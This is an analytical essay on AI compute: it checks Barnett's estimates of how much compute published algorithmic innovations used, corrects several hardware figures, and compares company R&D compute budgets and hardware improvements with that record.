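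Barnett also counted only the paper that introduced each innovation. Later teams often use far more compute to check that an idea still works in larger models. These checks can matter because an innovation's advantage can grow with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers and small LSTMs, an older kind of language model, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same performance. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extrapolation, they estimate that it would need about 77 times as much at the compute levels of 2017 and hundreds of times as much at those of 2023. The experiments in the original Transformer paper could therefore show only a small part of the design's advantage.

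Most innovations don't seem to need follow-up experiments that use so much compute. Gundlach and colleagues also compared a modern Transformer with a version without several later improvements, including RMSNorm and two others in Barnett's catalogue. The benefit of these improvements hardly changed with scale. But the models had at most 29 million parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

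The experiments of closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also largely missing, because Barnett included only innovations used in open models. These companies often work at the largest scales, and the compute used in their experiments could be growing at a different rate. Epoch AI reports that the compute for training frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, twice as fast as Barnett's figure for experiments. Either experiments have become smaller relative to final training runs, or the larger experiments are no longer published, but we can't tell which from the published papers.

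Post-training is missing too. In this later stage, developers adjust a pretrained model, for example by rewarding it for correct answers. Barnett notes that post-training usually took much less compute than pretraining, but that this might change as companies spend more on reinforcement learning. The latest innovation he covers dates from December 2024, three months after OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

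### Later studies of research papers

The best check on Barnett's capacity trend is *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026). They used a language model to extract the GPUs mentioned in 13,921 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language processing. For each paper, they took the largest set-up and multiplied the number of GPUs by each GPU's peak 16-bit throughput. The median total rose from about 91 to 1,248 TFLOP/s in five years, or 1.7× a year.

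That is slower than Barnett's 2.14× but well within his interval. Part of the difference may come from number formats, since Chen and colleagues used 16-bit peaks throughout, so a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit doesn't count as growth. By their estimate, compute still grew faster than 16-bit price-performance, which improved 1.41× a year, but the difference implies that spending on hardware grew only about 1.2× a year.

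The median paper in 2020 used hardware with less throughput than a single V100, and the median paper in 2025 used the equivalent of four A100s, a nearly 14-fold increase. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to newer chips and to more papers using three to eight GPUs. The share of papers using one or two GPUs fell from 49.5% to 35.9%, and the A100 replaced the V100 as the most common chip in 2023. An A100 has 2.5 times the peak 16-bit throughput of a V100, so the switch from V100s to A100s alone explains about a third of the growth on a log scale.

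Better reporting may explain some of the rest. When a paper named a GPU but didn't give the number used, Chen and colleagues assumed a single GPU in some of their descriptive statistics. About half of the papers that named a GPU in 2020 left out the number, compared with about one in seven in 2025. If the medians include these papers, they overstate the growth.

Hao and colleagues found less evidence of growth in the number of chips when they examined 5,889 foundation-model papers accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, and most used between one and eight throughout the period. Because the number of GPUs held steady, a typical project's capacity could grow only through better chips. However, the study covers only three years, and fewer than one in five of the papers reported the number of GPUs.

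Both studies describe ordinary research, while Barnett's catalogue contains ideas that ended up in leading models. Ten of his 23 capacity figures exceed 6,048 TFLOP/s, a level that only 5% of the papers in Chen and colleagues' sample reach. Within that sample, the top fifth of papers had at least 84% of the total hardware capacity in each year from 2020 to 2023. A trend in the median is a poor guide to these top papers, which probably resemble Barnett's more closely than the median paper does.

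Neither study checks the 2.53× figure for FLOP. Chen and colleagues looked into measuring the compute that papers used by examining 240 papers that reported GPUs. Only 92 gave any relevant information, such as running time or number of runs, and it came in too many different forms to combine. Papers that use a company's model over the internet may report no GPUs, even though their experiments can use a lot of compute in the company's data centres.

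## Do larger experiments go with more capable hardware?

In Barnett's catalogue, experiments that used more FLOP generally ran on hardware with more capacity. He plotted one against the other and concluded that the growth in experiment FLOP is "likely at least partially due to increased hardware capacity". He did not report a correlation coefficient, so the coefficients below are new calculations from his published table.

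### The 15 innovations with both figures

Only 15 of the 36 innovations have figures for both FLOP and capacity. The last column is FLOP divided by capacity, which gives the time the hardware would need at peak throughput.

| Innovation | Year | Capacity (TFLOP/s) | FLOP | Days at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | 23 | 9.0 × 10^18 | 4.6 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 85 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 5.5 |
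| Memory-efficient attention | 2021 | 123 | 2.0 × 10^18 | 0.2 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 149 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 10.6 |
| AdamW | 2017 | 329 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.6 |
| Rotary position embedding | 2021 | 1,000 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1.1 |
| LLM.int8() | 2022 | 1,248 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 12.9 |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 1,440 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 4.5 |
| Line-level de-duplication | 2019 | 2,000 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 16.0 |
| Grouped query attention | 2023 | 2,200 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 10.0 |
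| FlashAttention | 2022 | 2,540 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.8 |
| FP8-LM | 2023 | 15,824 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 79 |
| GPipe | 2018 | 16,189 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 1.3 |
| Tensor parallelism | 2019 | 64,000 | 7.0 × 10^22 | 12.6 |
| Context parallelism | 2023 | 400,000 | 9.7 × 10^20 | 0.03 |

Capacity and FLOP each vary by a factor of more than 10,000, so without logarithms the two or three largest experiments would almost entirely determine the result.

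A straight line fitted to log FLOP against log capacity has a slope of 0.89, so ten times the capacity goes with about 7.7 times the FLOP. The correlation is 0.76, so capacity accounts for 58% of the variation in log FLOP. Publication date alone accounts for 20%. Even so, a typical experiment's FLOP differs from the line's prediction by a factor of about eight.

Capacity and FLOP both grew over time, and any two quantities that grow over time tend to correlate, even if they are unrelated. Adding publication date to the regression as a second explanatory variable allows for this, because it in effect compares papers from the same period. The slope for capacity then barely changes, at 0.87. FLOP grew 1.75× a year across these 15 innovations, but only 1.03× a year with capacity held fixed.

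Three papers from the autumn of 2019, on RMSNorm, line-level de-duplication and tensor parallelism, illustrate the pattern. From the smallest experiment to the largest, hardware capacity rises 428-fold and FLOP 509-fold. The papers appeared within seven weeks of each other, so their dates can't explain either increase.

With only fifteen data points, these estimates are not very precise. The 95% interval for the slope is 0.44 to 1.33 before controlling for date. The interval for the remaining time trend is 0.56× to 1.9× a year, so FLOP at a fixed capacity could have been almost halving or almost doubling every year.

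### How much depends on one row

Context parallelism has six times the capacity of any other row, but six of the other experiments used more FLOP. Excluding it raises the slope from 0.89 to 1.26 and the correlation from 0.76 to 0.89. A slope below 1 suggests that experiments on larger systems tend to need less time at peak throughput, and a slope above 1 suggests that they need more, so the direction of the trend depends on whether this one row is included.

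There is good reason to distrust that row, because Barnett's 400,000 TFLOP/s looks like the sum of five separate systems. The paper behind it, *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (2023), describes tests on 8 A100s, 32 A100s and three groups of Google's TPU chips. Multiplying the number in each system's name by the peak throughput per chip gives a total of about 407,000 TFLOP/s. The team used the TPUs to measure how long a text would fit in memory and how efficiently the chips ran. It fine-tuned a language model with 13 billion parameters on just the 32 A100s, which have a combined 16-bit peak of 9,984 TFLOP/s, and limited the length of the texts in that run because of its cloud computing budget.

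Replacing 400,000 with 9,984 gives a slope of 1.20 and a correlation of 0.88, nearly the same as the results without that row. With the lower figure, the 9.7 × 10^20 FLOP would take about 27 hours at peak throughput instead of 40 minutes.

Barnett's figure for FP8-LM, a method for training with 8-bit numbers, seems too low. It is 15,824 TFLOP/s, the 16-bit peak of 16 H100s. *FP8-LM* (2023) reports spreading its models over 32 to 128 H100s, and its set-up for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, needs at least 32 chips to hold one copy. Sixteen H100s would also have needed 79 days at peak throughput, or more than six months at the 39% utilisation that the team measured for the largest model in 16-bit arithmetic. At that utilisation, 128 chips would need less than a month.

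Correcting both rows, using 128 H100s for FP8-LM, gives a slope of 1.13 and a correlation of 0.91. Holding date fixed still leaves no growth over time. The corrections make the relationship tighter, so errors in the hardware figures probably didn't produce it. But changing two of the 15 rows has moved the slope between 0.89 and 1.26, and nobody has checked the other 13 in the same way.

### The largest recent experiments are missing

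Twelve innovations, all from 2022 or later, have a FLOP figure but no capacity figure. Ten of them used more than 10^22 FLOP, compared with two of the 15 in the regression. The median experiment without a capacity figure used about 150 times as much compute as the median experiment with one.

Capacity accounts for nearly all the growth in FLOP among the 15 experiments, but the date-adjusted result can explain less about the faster growth in the full catalogue, which depends heavily on experiments whose hardware is unknown.

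The most compute-intensive row in the catalogue, multi-token prediction, is one of these. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) reports that training all of its models took around 500,000 GPU-hours on A100s and H100s. That could mean about 690 chips for a month or 110 chips for six months. Capacity would be between 36,000 and 680,000 TFLOP/s, depending on the duration and the mix of chips. Across that range, the experiment used 4 to 56 times as much FLOP as the original fitted line predicts. If the other missing experiments are similar, the true slope is steeper than 0.89.

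Some researchers leave out hardware details because they regard FLOP as the better measure. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) describes about 670 training runs and gives the exact FLOP for each, from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20. On a standard checklist, the researchers answered yes to whether they had described the type of chips, the memory and the running time. They pointed to the FLOP figures, which they called the "hardware-agnostic" metric and the convention in research on scaling laws (formulas that predict how a model improves with more parameters, data and compute). Both scaling-law studies in Barnett's catalogue have a figure for FLOP but none for capacity.

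Another reason, Barnett suggests, is that companies may not want to reveal what hardware they have. If the companies with the most chips are the most secretive, the missing rows are not a random sample, and there is no simple way to correct for them.

Like Barnett's plot, the regression also leaves out eight innovations that have a capacity figure but negligible FLOP. Some of them used very large systems. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) combined several ways of dividing a model among chips and ran training steps for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs. The system sustained 502,000 TFLOP/s, enough to do as much arithmetic as all the published runs in the Transformer paper in 80 seconds.

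The eight innovations whose FLOP Barnett treated as negligible could therefore have used more than some experiments he did count. The correlation depends heavily on the value assumed for them. If each had used 10^19 FLOP, for example, the correlation across all 23 innovations would fall to 0.20. Leaving them out is reasonable for a study of experiments that train models, but the finding then covers only those experiments and offers little evidence about research on how to run large clusters.

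The capacity figure for that 3,072-chip system is also wrong. Barnett lists 479,232 TFLOP/s, which is less than the system achieved in practice. His figure equals 3,072 times 156 TFLOP/s, half the A100's 16-bit peak. The full peak gives 958,464 TFLOP/s, which is consistent with the 52% utilisation that Narayanan and colleagues report.

### Part of the correlation is arithmetic

An experiment's total FLOP equals its hardware capacity multiplied by running time and utilisation. We should therefore expect some correlation between total FLOP and capacity, even if the amount of hardware has no influence on how long researchers run it.

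The "days at peak" column equals running time multiplied by utilisation, and for 12 of the 15 experiments it lies between 0.6 and 16 days. Capacity varies far more. Shuffling the 15 values in this column at random among the papers and multiplying each by its new paper's capacity would give FLOP figures with a correlation with capacity of about 0.8, slightly higher than the actual 0.76. The observed correlation is therefore what one would expect if running time were unrelated to capacity.

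The correlation is still informative. Researchers with ten times the capacity could have run experiments of the same size in a tenth of the time. If they had all done so, the slope would be zero, which the interval of 0.44 to 1.33 excludes. So researchers with more hardware mostly ran larger experiments. But teams that plan larger experiments also ask for more chips, so the correlation can't show whether more hardware led to larger experiments or the reverse.

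Estimating FLOP from chip time, as "Attention Is All You Need" does for the Transformer, can strengthen the correlation further. If the assumed speed per chip is too high, it inflates capacity and FLOP by the same factor. On a plot of FLOP against capacity, this error moves the point diagonally upwards, along the trend the plot is meant to test.

The tensor parallelism row is probably a case of this. *Megatron-LM* (2019), which introduced the method, reports the number of GPUs and training time for three GPT-2-style models. The largest, with 8.3 billion parameters, ran on 512 V100s for about nine days. The three runs took about 6,200 GPU-days in total. The paper also says that 39 TFLOP/s is 30% of a single GPU's peak, which implies a peak of 130 TFLOP/s. Multiplying the GPU-days by that peak gives 6.99 × 10^22 FLOP, almost exactly Barnett's figure of 6.98 × 10^22.

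If he did calculate it that way, he did not adjust for utilisation. Counting operations with the six-FLOP rule gives about 1.05 × 10^22 for the same three runs, less than a sixth as much. The team also trained several models of another type, BERT, which would account for part of the difference.

The FLOP figure for FP8-LM doesn't have this problem. FP8-LM trained models with 7, 13 and 175 billion parameters in both 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Applying the six-FLOP rule to each model's parameters and training tokens, then doubling the result for the two formats, gives 1.08 × 10^23, the same as Barnett's figure. His apparent mistake about the number of chips therefore affects only capacity. The catalogue seems to mix the two methods, so the errors in the two columns are linked by construction in only some rows.

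### More chips or better chips?

A team can raise its capacity by waiting for a better chip or by buying more of the same one, and a correlation with capacity doesn't distinguish between the two. For a few innovations, the original papers give enough detail to tell which happened. The table compares each innovation's hardware with the Transformer team's eight P100s, using the corrected capacities.

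| Experiments | Chips | Capacity (TFLOP/s) | Number of chips, relative to Transformer | Peak per chip, relative to Transformer | Log share of better chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 8 P100s | 84.8 | 1× | 1× | – |
| Tensor parallelism, 2019 | 512 V100s | 64,000 | 64× | 12× | 37% |
| Combined parallelism (Narayanan and colleagues), 2021 | 3,072 A100s | 958,464 | 384× | 29× | 36% |
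| Context parallelism, fine-tuning only, 2023 | 32 A100s | 9,984 | 4× | 29× | 71% |
| FP8-LM, largest set-up, 2023 | 128 H100s | 126,592 | 16× | 93× | 62% |

The log share of better chips ranges from 36% to 71% across the five papers. The low shares come from methods designed specifically to spread training over many chips. Five papers are too few to give a typical share, and these are not representative because four of them are about training or running models more efficiently on large systems.

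The range also depends on number format. The Transformer's capacity is based on 32-bit arithmetic, while the other four rows use 16-bit peaks. Using the 16-bit peak for its P100s too lowers the range to between 30% and 66%.

Capacity can be a misleading measure of scaling up. FP8-LM used a quarter as many chips as the tensor parallelism experiment but had twice the capacity, so it counts as having more hardware in the regression.

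### Eight chips in 2016 and 2022

Comparing equal numbers of chips isolates the effect of better chips. Eight P100s have a combined 32-bit peak of 84.8 TFLOP/s, while eight H100s have a combined 16-bit peak of about 7,900 TFLOP/s, 93 times as much.

The gain is 47-fold if the P100s also use 16-bit arithmetic. AIwire (2016) reported a 16-bit peak of up to 170 TFLOP/s for Nvidia's DGX-1, which has eight P100s. The gain is smaller with the slower H100 cards that plug into a standard server slot, because eight of them reach only about 6,050 TFLOP/s, according to Nvidia's data sheet.

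Throughput in actual training has risen too. *FP8-LM* reports 445 TFLOP/s per H100, or 45% of peak, in 16-bit training of the 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, eight chips would sustain about 3,560 TFLOP/s, compared with roughly 28 for the Transformer team's eight P100s at a third of their 32-bit peak. The H100's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, but the 8-bit method in *FP8-LM* processed only 45% more training examples per second than 16-bit training on this model, and 75% more on the largest model.

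Better chips alone can therefore give a small team much more capacity. Eight P100s have the second-lowest capacity of the hardware used for the 15 innovations in the regression, while eight H100s have more capacity than the hardware used for 11 of them. At one-third utilisation, eight H100s could do the arithmetic for any one of those 11 in less than two weeks, though some of the experiments might have needed changes to run on that hardware. A researcher who never had more than eight chips could have gone from Transformer-sized experiments to ones 70 times as large, such as those on line-level de-duplication.

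But eight H100s cost more than three times as much as eight P100s and use a lot more electricity. NVIDIA's *Tesla V100 Data Sheet* (2018) gives a maximum of 300 watts for the V100, the P100's successor, while the H100 can draw up to 700. The teams in the catalogue also generally didn't stay at eight chips. The tensor parallelism paper came only two years after the Transformer and used 64 times as many GPUs.

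Researchers with faster hardware also don't always run larger experiments. The 2021 work on memory-efficient attention, a way to compute attention without storing large intermediate results, used hardware with a capacity of 123 TFLOP/s. That matches the peak of a single TPU v3 chip and is nearly 50% more than the Transformer team had with eight P100s. Yet the experiments used a twentieth as much FLOP as the Transformer team's, the least of any of the 15. The method gives the same mathematical result as ordinary attention, so the researchers had little reason to train large models to test it.

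## How much compute do AI companies spend on experiments?

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that less than 10% of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The other $4.5 billion or so is an upper limit on what OpenAI spent on experiments, because it also covers synthetic data and models that were never released. That sum would still buy thousands of times as much compute as was used by the largest project in Barnett's catalogue of published innovations.

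### OpenAI's budget in 2024

Epoch AI's estimate starts from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and that journalists later reported on. OpenAI listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models, mostly for customers) and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years". Amortising spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so OpenAI spent more than $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread and counted $2 billion, which brings the R&D total to $5 billion with training included. A three-year spread would raise that total to $6 billion. The figures for the last quarter of 2024 were projections, and Epoch AI warns against treating the documents as completely reliable.

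Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025. It assumed, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, that the run for GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, out of roughly $480 million for all the final runs.

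Even if all three inputs were at the top of their ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, about a quarter of the R&D budget. So it is much more certain that final runs were a minority of spending than that their share was exactly 9.6%.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the cost of the final runs for models released about a quarter later, since companies pay for a model's development before its release. They worked out the cost of each run from its FLOP:

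cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Final training runs took an estimated 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models' final runs lowers the share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes R&D spending on Hailuo.

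The R&D totals may also be too small, which would make the final-run shares too high. MiniMax's $141 million covers the four quarters to September 2025, but Epoch AI elsewhere gives a figure of $142 million for the last three of those quarters alone. Z.ai's total covers only compute services from other companies, not the hardware that Z.ai owns.

Data from three companies, given the error bars, can't show whether companies behind the frontier experiment less, and Denain and Wu rightly don't draw a conclusion. Such companies might experiment less because they can copy what has already worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't.

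These shares are in dollars. The final-run share is larger in FLOP because experiments use chips less fully than final runs do. For example, if OpenAI's final runs achieved 35% utilisation and the rest of its R&D achieved 20%, then final runs would have accounted for 9.6% of the spending but about 16% of the FLOP.

### Budgets in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI projected spending about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, although GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's total spending on cloud compute rose faster than its R&D compute spending, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion. The R&D share fell from about 74% to 55% as OpenAI used more of its compute to serve customers.

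OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 are consistent with the projection but can't confirm it. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that R&D cost about $19 billion, a figure that includes R&D expenses other than compute.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That figure covers all uses. If about half goes to R&D, as in 2025, OpenAI will spend around $25 billion on R&D compute in 2026.

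Press reports put Anthropic's spending on R&D compute at $4.1 billion in 2025. They also gave a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, from which Epoch AI inferred that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on serving customers. Epoch AI calls these estimates somewhat speculative.

The filing that Anthropic made public in October 2026 for its share offering supports the total of $6.8 billion for 2025. Anthropic reported compute and infrastructure expenses of $4.381 billion for the first nine months of that year, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. The remaining $2.4 billion is plausible for the last quarter, since the expenses were $2.0 billion in the quarter before.

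Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports an estimate that most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. That implies Anthropic spent at least about $4.5 billion on R&D compute in six months, more than in all of 2025.

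| Company | Period | R&D compute | Serving customers | Final runs, share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $9 billion (projected) | about $7 billion | – |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | – |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | over $4.5 billion | under $3 billion | – |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | – | 22.6% |
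| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | – | 12.3% |

Spending has since grown even faster, partly because compute became more expensive. Anthropic's compute bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) to $9.9 billion in the third. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the bill rose from 48% of revenue to 58%. According to Sacra, Anthropic blamed its lower margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. The amount of compute therefore probably grew less than spending, which rose 76%.

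Anthropic has also committed to much more compute in the future. By November 2026, its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895 billion, with terms running as late as 2045. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a plan to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56–63 billion before fees. Anthropic may spend some of this money on infrastructure.

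### Converting dollars to FLOP

OpenAI's $4.5 billion of R&D compute outside final runs in 2024 converts to FLOP in three steps:

1. At $2 per H100-hour, $4.5 billion rents 2.25 billion H100-hours, or 8.1 × 10^12 seconds of chip time.
2. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, that time would allow 8.0 × 10^27 FLOP.
3. At 20% utilisation, the chips would actually perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

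The largest entry in Barnett's catalogue, the 2024 paper on multi-token prediction, used 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 4,100 times less than OpenAI's budget for the year would have bought. Measured in chip time, which requires no assumption about utilisation, the budget would have bought 4,500 times the project's 500,000 GPU-hours. These ratios compare a company's whole year with a single paper, so they don't imply that any one OpenAI experiment was thousands of times larger.

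Both the price and the utilisation are assumptions, and changing them moves the result considerably:

| Price per H100-hour | 10% utilisation | 20% utilisation | 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^27 |
| $2 | 0.8 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^27 |
| $3 | 0.5 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^27 |

The highest result is seven times the lowest, but even the lowest is about 1,400 times the multi-token prediction project.

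Utilisation could be lower still for some research. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, in which a model spends a lot of time generating answers, they assume 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At $2 an hour and 5% utilisation, the result would be 4 × 10^26 FLOP, about 1,000 times the largest published project.

The size of OpenAI's fleet suggests that 1.6 × 10^27 is somewhat too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate, OpenAI had an average of about 214,000 over the year for all purposes. At $2 an hour, $4.5 billion would rent 256,000 H100s all year, which is more than that average.

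OpenAI may have paid more than $2 an hour, or its bill may have included costs other than chip time. Epoch AI's guess about amortised research spending could also be too high. If experiments and other R&D outside final runs took about two-thirds of the fleet, the same as their share of the budget, they used roughly 0.9 × 10^27 FLOP at 20% utilisation. That is still about 2,300 times the compute used by the largest published project.

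### How much of OpenAI's growth came from better hardware?

OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses, which makes it possible to separate growth in the size of its fleet from improvement in the hardware. Epoch AI converted this capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak 8-bit throughput.

| End of year | Power capacity (GW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
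|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 917 |
| Growth over two years | 9.5× | 16.9× | 1.8× |
| Log share | 80% | 100% | 20% |

OpenAI's electrical power use roughly tripled each year, while its computing power roughly quadrupled. Better hardware, measured as throughput per watt, therefore accounted for about a fifth of the growth in computing power on a log scale. That share rose from 17% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, as Blackwell chips arrived. A GB200 has about 1.8 times the 8-bit throughput of an H100 per watt of server power. The fleet as a whole improves more slowly because OpenAI keeps its older chips running.

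The 1.8-fold improvement depends on an assumption about which chips OpenAI used. OpenAI disclosed its power but not its chips, so Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. If new chips took longer than expected to reach OpenAI, its fleet contained fewer Blackwells than Epoch AI assumed, and the hardware share was smaller. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the fleet at the end of 2025 is 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents.

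The share of compute growth that comes from better hardware also depends on whether one measures the amount of hardware in watts, chips or dollars. Newer chips draw more power, so OpenAI's number of chips grew more slowly than its power capacity. Epoch AI's wattages and chip mix imply that OpenAI had roughly 180,000 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.2 million two years later. The number of chips therefore grew between six and seven times, while the average chip became about 2.5 times as fast. By this count, better chips supplied about a third of the growth in compute.

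The share is larger still when measured in dollars. OpenAI's compute spending grew 2.4-fold from 2024 to 2025, while its average fleet grew about 4.2-fold, so cheaper compute accounts for around 40% of the growth. Some of the drop in cost came from market prices instead of better chips, since the same H100 rented for about $3 an hour in 2023 and the low $2s during 2024. By May 2026, however, prices had risen about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI.

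All three calculations cover OpenAI's whole fleet, including the chips that serve customers. R&D compute grew more slowly than the fleet because its share of the budget fell. If R&D's share of the fleet matched its share of spending, R&D compute grew about threefold from 2024 to 2025, although spending on it rose only 1.8-fold. That is fairly close to the 2.5× a year that Barnett found for published innovations, but the OpenAI figure covers a single year, relies on a projected budget and includes final training runs.

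### More experiments or larger ones?

Company accounts can't show whether the extra money bought more experiments or larger ones. OpenAI's 2024 budget outside final training runs was enough for thousands of projects like the multi-token prediction paper, or for between 18 and 160 repeats of GPT-4o's final training run, which Epoch AI estimates used 1–5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The number of experiments per OpenAI experimenter reached a record in August 2026, which suggests that at least part of the extra compute went into running more experiments. The average size of an experiment could also have risen or fallen.

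Barnett's catalogue doesn't settle the question for published work either, because his totals rise whether researchers train more models or bigger ones.

Some of the extra money, perhaps most of it, may have gone to synthetic data, or chips may have spent more of their time idle. The accounts would show the same growth in either case.

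## How much of the growth in training compute comes from better hardware?

Since 2018, better chips have accounted for roughly a quarter of the growth in compute for the largest final training runs. The rest came from developers using more chips and running them for longer. For the leading AI supercomputers, better chips account for about half of the growth in compute. Before 2010, better hardware could account for almost all of the growth in training compute.

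Final training runs are much better documented than experiments. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* covers more than 3,000 models and grades each estimate, from "confident" (accurate within a factor of 3) to "speculative" (within a factor of 30). Even errors that large hardly change the slope of a trend over many years. Where developers also disclosed the chip type, chip count and training time, one can divide the growth among these factors.

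The result may not carry over to experiments, because these records cover only final runs. Compute for experiments could be estimated from compute for final runs if it were always the same multiple, but the multiple seems to vary. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, based partly on accounts of how GPT-3 and two other language models were developed. OpenAI's spending in 2024 implies a multiple of about ten, but that figure covers everything the company did in a year, while the lower estimate covers the work on a single model.

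### Training compute and Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and people often apply it to computing speed too. Sevilla and colleagues found that the compute used to train milestone models doubled every 21.3 months between 1952 and 2010, with a 95% interval of 17 to 29 months. If hardware speed doubled every 24 months, it accounted for 21.3/24, or 89%, of that growth on a log scale. At the upper end of the interval, training compute would have grown more slowly than hardware speed.

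OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis with a 2019 addendum, gives a doubling time of about two years for training compute from 1959 to 2012, which better hardware alone could explain. Neither this estimate nor the earlier-era estimate from Sevilla and colleagues is precise, because Sevilla and colleagues had only 19 models for 58 years and OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude in its older data. But both estimates show much slower growth than in the years that followed.

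After 2010, training compute doubled about every 5.7 months, or grew 4.3× a year. Hardware that kept to Moore's law, doubling every 24 months, could account for only 5.7/24, or 24%, of these doublings. The contribution from everything else, such as larger budgets and longer runs, grew by less than 5% a year before 2010 and about threefold a year afterward.

The 24% may be too low for the first few years, around when researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs instead of ordinary processors. Moore's law doesn't include the resulting jump in hardware speed, although that jump depended on researchers choosing to switch.

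### Why OpenAI's 3.4-month estimate changed

In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the compute used for well-known AI results had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than 10× a year. At that pace, Moore's law would explain 14% of the growth. OpenAI said that better hardware contributed, but that the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

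Two of OpenAI's worked examples show the division. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular, and Xception, a 2016 network, both classify images, and OpenAI assumed 33% utilisation for each.

| | AlexNet | Xception | Increase | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 | 60 | 30× | 50% |
| Peak throughput per chip (TFLOP/s) | 1.58 | 8.5 | 5.4× | 25% |
| Training time (days) | 5.5 | 30 | 5.5× | 25% |
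| Total FLOP | 5.0 × 10^17 | 4.4 × 10^20 | 880× | 100% |

OpenAI's estimate of the growth rate was about right for its period. Sevilla and colleagues analyzed 31 models from September 2012 to December 2017, about twice OpenAI's sample, and found a doubling time of 3.7 months. But the pace didn't last. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017.

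Growth may have slowed after 2017, but Sevilla and colleagues favor the explanation that OpenAI fitted one line through both ordinary models and the exceptionally large ones that a few rich companies began to train in late 2015. The jump between the two groups would have made growth look faster than it was within either. They acknowledge that they first sorted the models into groups by eye.

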